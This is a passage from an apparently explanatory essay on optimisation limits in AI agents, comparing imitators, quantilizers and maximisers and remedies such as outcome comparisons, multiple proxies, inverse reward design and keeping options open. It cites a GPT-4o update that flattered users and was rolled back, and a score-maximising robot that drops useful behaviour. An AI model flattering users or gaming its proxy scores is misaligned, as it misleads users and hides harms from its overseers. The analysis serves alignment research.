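*Unidentified* benefits are benefits of ordinary behaviour that nobody has recognised. For example, a nurse might chat with patients while she changes their dressings. She sometimes notices that one has become confused and calls a doctor, but neither she nor the hospital thinks of the chatting as a medical check.

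*Unprecedented* benefits would come from actions that nobody in the base distribution takes, such as a cure that no human researcher would have tried.

The table sets out what happens to each. Its entries are inferences from how the agents work, not experimental findings.

| | Known but unmeasured | Unidentified | Unprecedented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Provides as much as people do | Provides as much as people do, if it copies them faithfully | Never provides it |
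| Quantilizer | Provides more or less than people do, depending on which actions score well | The same, but nobody can estimate which | Never provides it |
| Maximiser | Provides it only if the top-scoring action does | The same | The same |
| Recovery later | Likely once somebody finds a rough measure, if the opportunity remains | Possible by going back to the old behaviour, if that still exists | Only if somebody thinks of the action or discovers it by experiment |

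Suppose the hospital brings in a robot to change dressings and scores it by the number of patients it treats in a shift. A maximiser doesn't chat, because chatting takes time. A 0.1-quantilizer doesn't chat either if the quickest tenth of nurses' visits are silent. The hospital may later see more cases of confusion that staff caught too late, but it has no obvious reason to connect them with the robot.

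An imitator would keep chatting if its training recordings include enough of these conversations. If a useful habit appears in one visit in a thousand, a sample of 500 visits has a 61% chance of missing it. A camera that records hands but not voices will always miss the conversation. Designers can therefore lose an unidentified benefit while building the base distribution, before any optimisation starts, and Taylor's bound does not cover that loss.

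The hospital can recover a benefit without identifying it. If patients seem to be doing worse, it can return the work to nurses, and the checks for confusion come back with them. Similarly, OpenAI didn't need to measure GPT-4o's warmth to bring it back, because it could restore the model. This works only while the old behaviour survives, and it may not survive if the hospital has dismissed its nurses or if later robots learn from recordings of earlier robots.

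An imitator or quantilizer that misses an unprecedented benefit leaves people no worse off than before. The loss is relative to a maximiser, which can find actions no person would take but provides a benefit missing from its score only by luck. Limiting optimisation therefore gives up a chance of unprecedented benefits whose size nobody can estimate from records of what people do. The loss is permanent only if the opportunity closes before somebody else finds the action.

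### Judging whole results

People who can't list everything they value can still compare complete results. The operators could show judges unlabelled samples from the limited agent and from the base distribution, and ask which they prefer. If the judges prefer the samples from the base distribution even though the agent's score higher on U, then U probably omits something, even if no judge can name it.

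The expert testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt off were reacting in roughly this way, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have listened to them. But the users who tried the update preferred it. People who judge an answer just after reading it cannot account for harm that develops over weeks, so they need to see later results as well.

Judges also need to see sets of results. In the experiment on creative writing, comparisons of single stories overwhelmingly favoured the assistants and did not show that the stories had become alike. Showing judges ten stories from each model would have revealed the similarity. Replacing the judges with software is risky, because *Artificial Hivemind* found that automated judges and reward models often match human ratings poorly where people's tastes differ.

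The number of comparisons also limits what the operators can detect. They need about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that judges prefer one source 55% of the time. If a benefit occurs in one action in a thousand, they need about 3,000 samples from the base distribution for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

This method should therefore cover benefits that are known but unmeasured, and unidentified ones that are common and visible enough to affect the judges' overall impression. It can't cover unprecedented benefits, because neither set of samples contains them.

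### Using several proxies

The operators could also use several measures of success, so that one covers what another leaves out. If each of five measures has an independent 50% chance of missing a given benefit, the chance that all five miss it is only about 3%. But the same people usually design all the measures. If there is a 30% chance that the benefit has never occurred to any of them, the chance that every measure misses it is at least 30%, however many they write.

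OpenAI already had many reward signals and several kinds of test when it released the flattering update. Adding another signal made the problem worse, apparently because it weakened the influence of one that had been working. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The flattering answer has the higher average, 7.5 to 6. A rule that no proxy score may fall below its present level would reject the flattering answer, but it would also block any improvement that slightly lowers one score.

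Neth mentions the proposal to judge an economy by a range of indicators instead of national income alone, and thinks this may sometimes help but doesn't solve the problem. Using several proxies can protect a known but unmeasured benefit if one of them varies with it. It can protect an unidentified benefit in the same way, but only by chance. A quantilizer never takes the action that would produce an unprecedented benefit, so even a proxy that would reward that benefit doesn't help.

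### Making the agent uncertain about its objective

*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the agent treat its reward function as evidence about what the designers want. The designers wrote the function with certain situations in mind, and the agent assumes only that it works well in those. If the true reward gives weights w to the features of an outcome, the method assumes that the designers write down weights w′ with a probability proportional to

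exp(β·w·φ(w′))

Here φ(w′) is the average amount of each feature that results from optimising w′ in the situations the designers considered, and β is how reliably they choose a good w′. The agent works backwards from w′ to a range of possible true weights. In the original example, the designers never thought about lava, so a robot that encounters it has no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The robot plans for the unfavourable possibilities and walks round the lava.

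The same caution can lose benefits. Suppose the designers of the trading agent never considered a panic, so the agent thinks it equally likely that steady buying has an omitted value of −20, 0 or +20. The buying earns 4, so in the worst case it is worth −16. A cautious agent instead places trade 9, which earns 9 and has no effect on other investors, so the pension funds miss the benefit of steady buying.

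An agent does better if it can ask its operators whether the effect is good. There is a one-in-three chance that they say yes, and that answer would raise the value of buying to 24, which is 15 more than trade 9. The question is therefore worth at least 5 on average, provided that the operators know the answer and reply before the panic ends.

So uncertainty seems to help with known but unmeasured benefits when the agent asks about them, and it may also uncover benefits nobody has identified. A dressing robot that registers conversation as a feature could ask whether the chatting matters, and the question might prompt the hospital to find out. An agent could also ask about an unprecedented action before taking it, which none of the other methods allows. But an agent can ask only about features it represents. A robot that records only hands and bandages has no uncertainty about conversation,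 so it would not ask about it.

### Keeping options open

The remaining remedy is to make sure people can still change course after they learn more. OpenAI could undo its flattering update in about a day because it still had the previous version, and it could bring back GPT-4o months later for the same reason. Keeping options open only preserves the chance to recover benefits of all three kinds. People must also have kept the right option and be able to use it before the opportunity passes, which is difficult in a panic that is over in hours.

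Keeping options open also costs money. If an old water source costs a town 1 unit a year to maintain, and there is a 3% chance each year of discovering that it is worth 40, keeping it is worthwhile because the expected gain is 1.2. For an unidentified benefit, nobody can estimate the probability or the value. The case for keeping such options is strongest where they are cheap or where the loss would be irreversible. Old model versions and original recordings are cheap to store, while a skilled workforce is far more expensive to maintain but may be impossible to rebuild.

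If a limited agent already imitates people part of the time, to keep a share of the benefits in its base distribution, the operators could give those decisions to people instead. That would also preserve skills and habits that people might need again. To find unprecedented benefits, the operators would need to separately set aside some room for trying new actions on a small scale, where a bad result would be tolerable and somebody would be looking for effects that the score leaves out.
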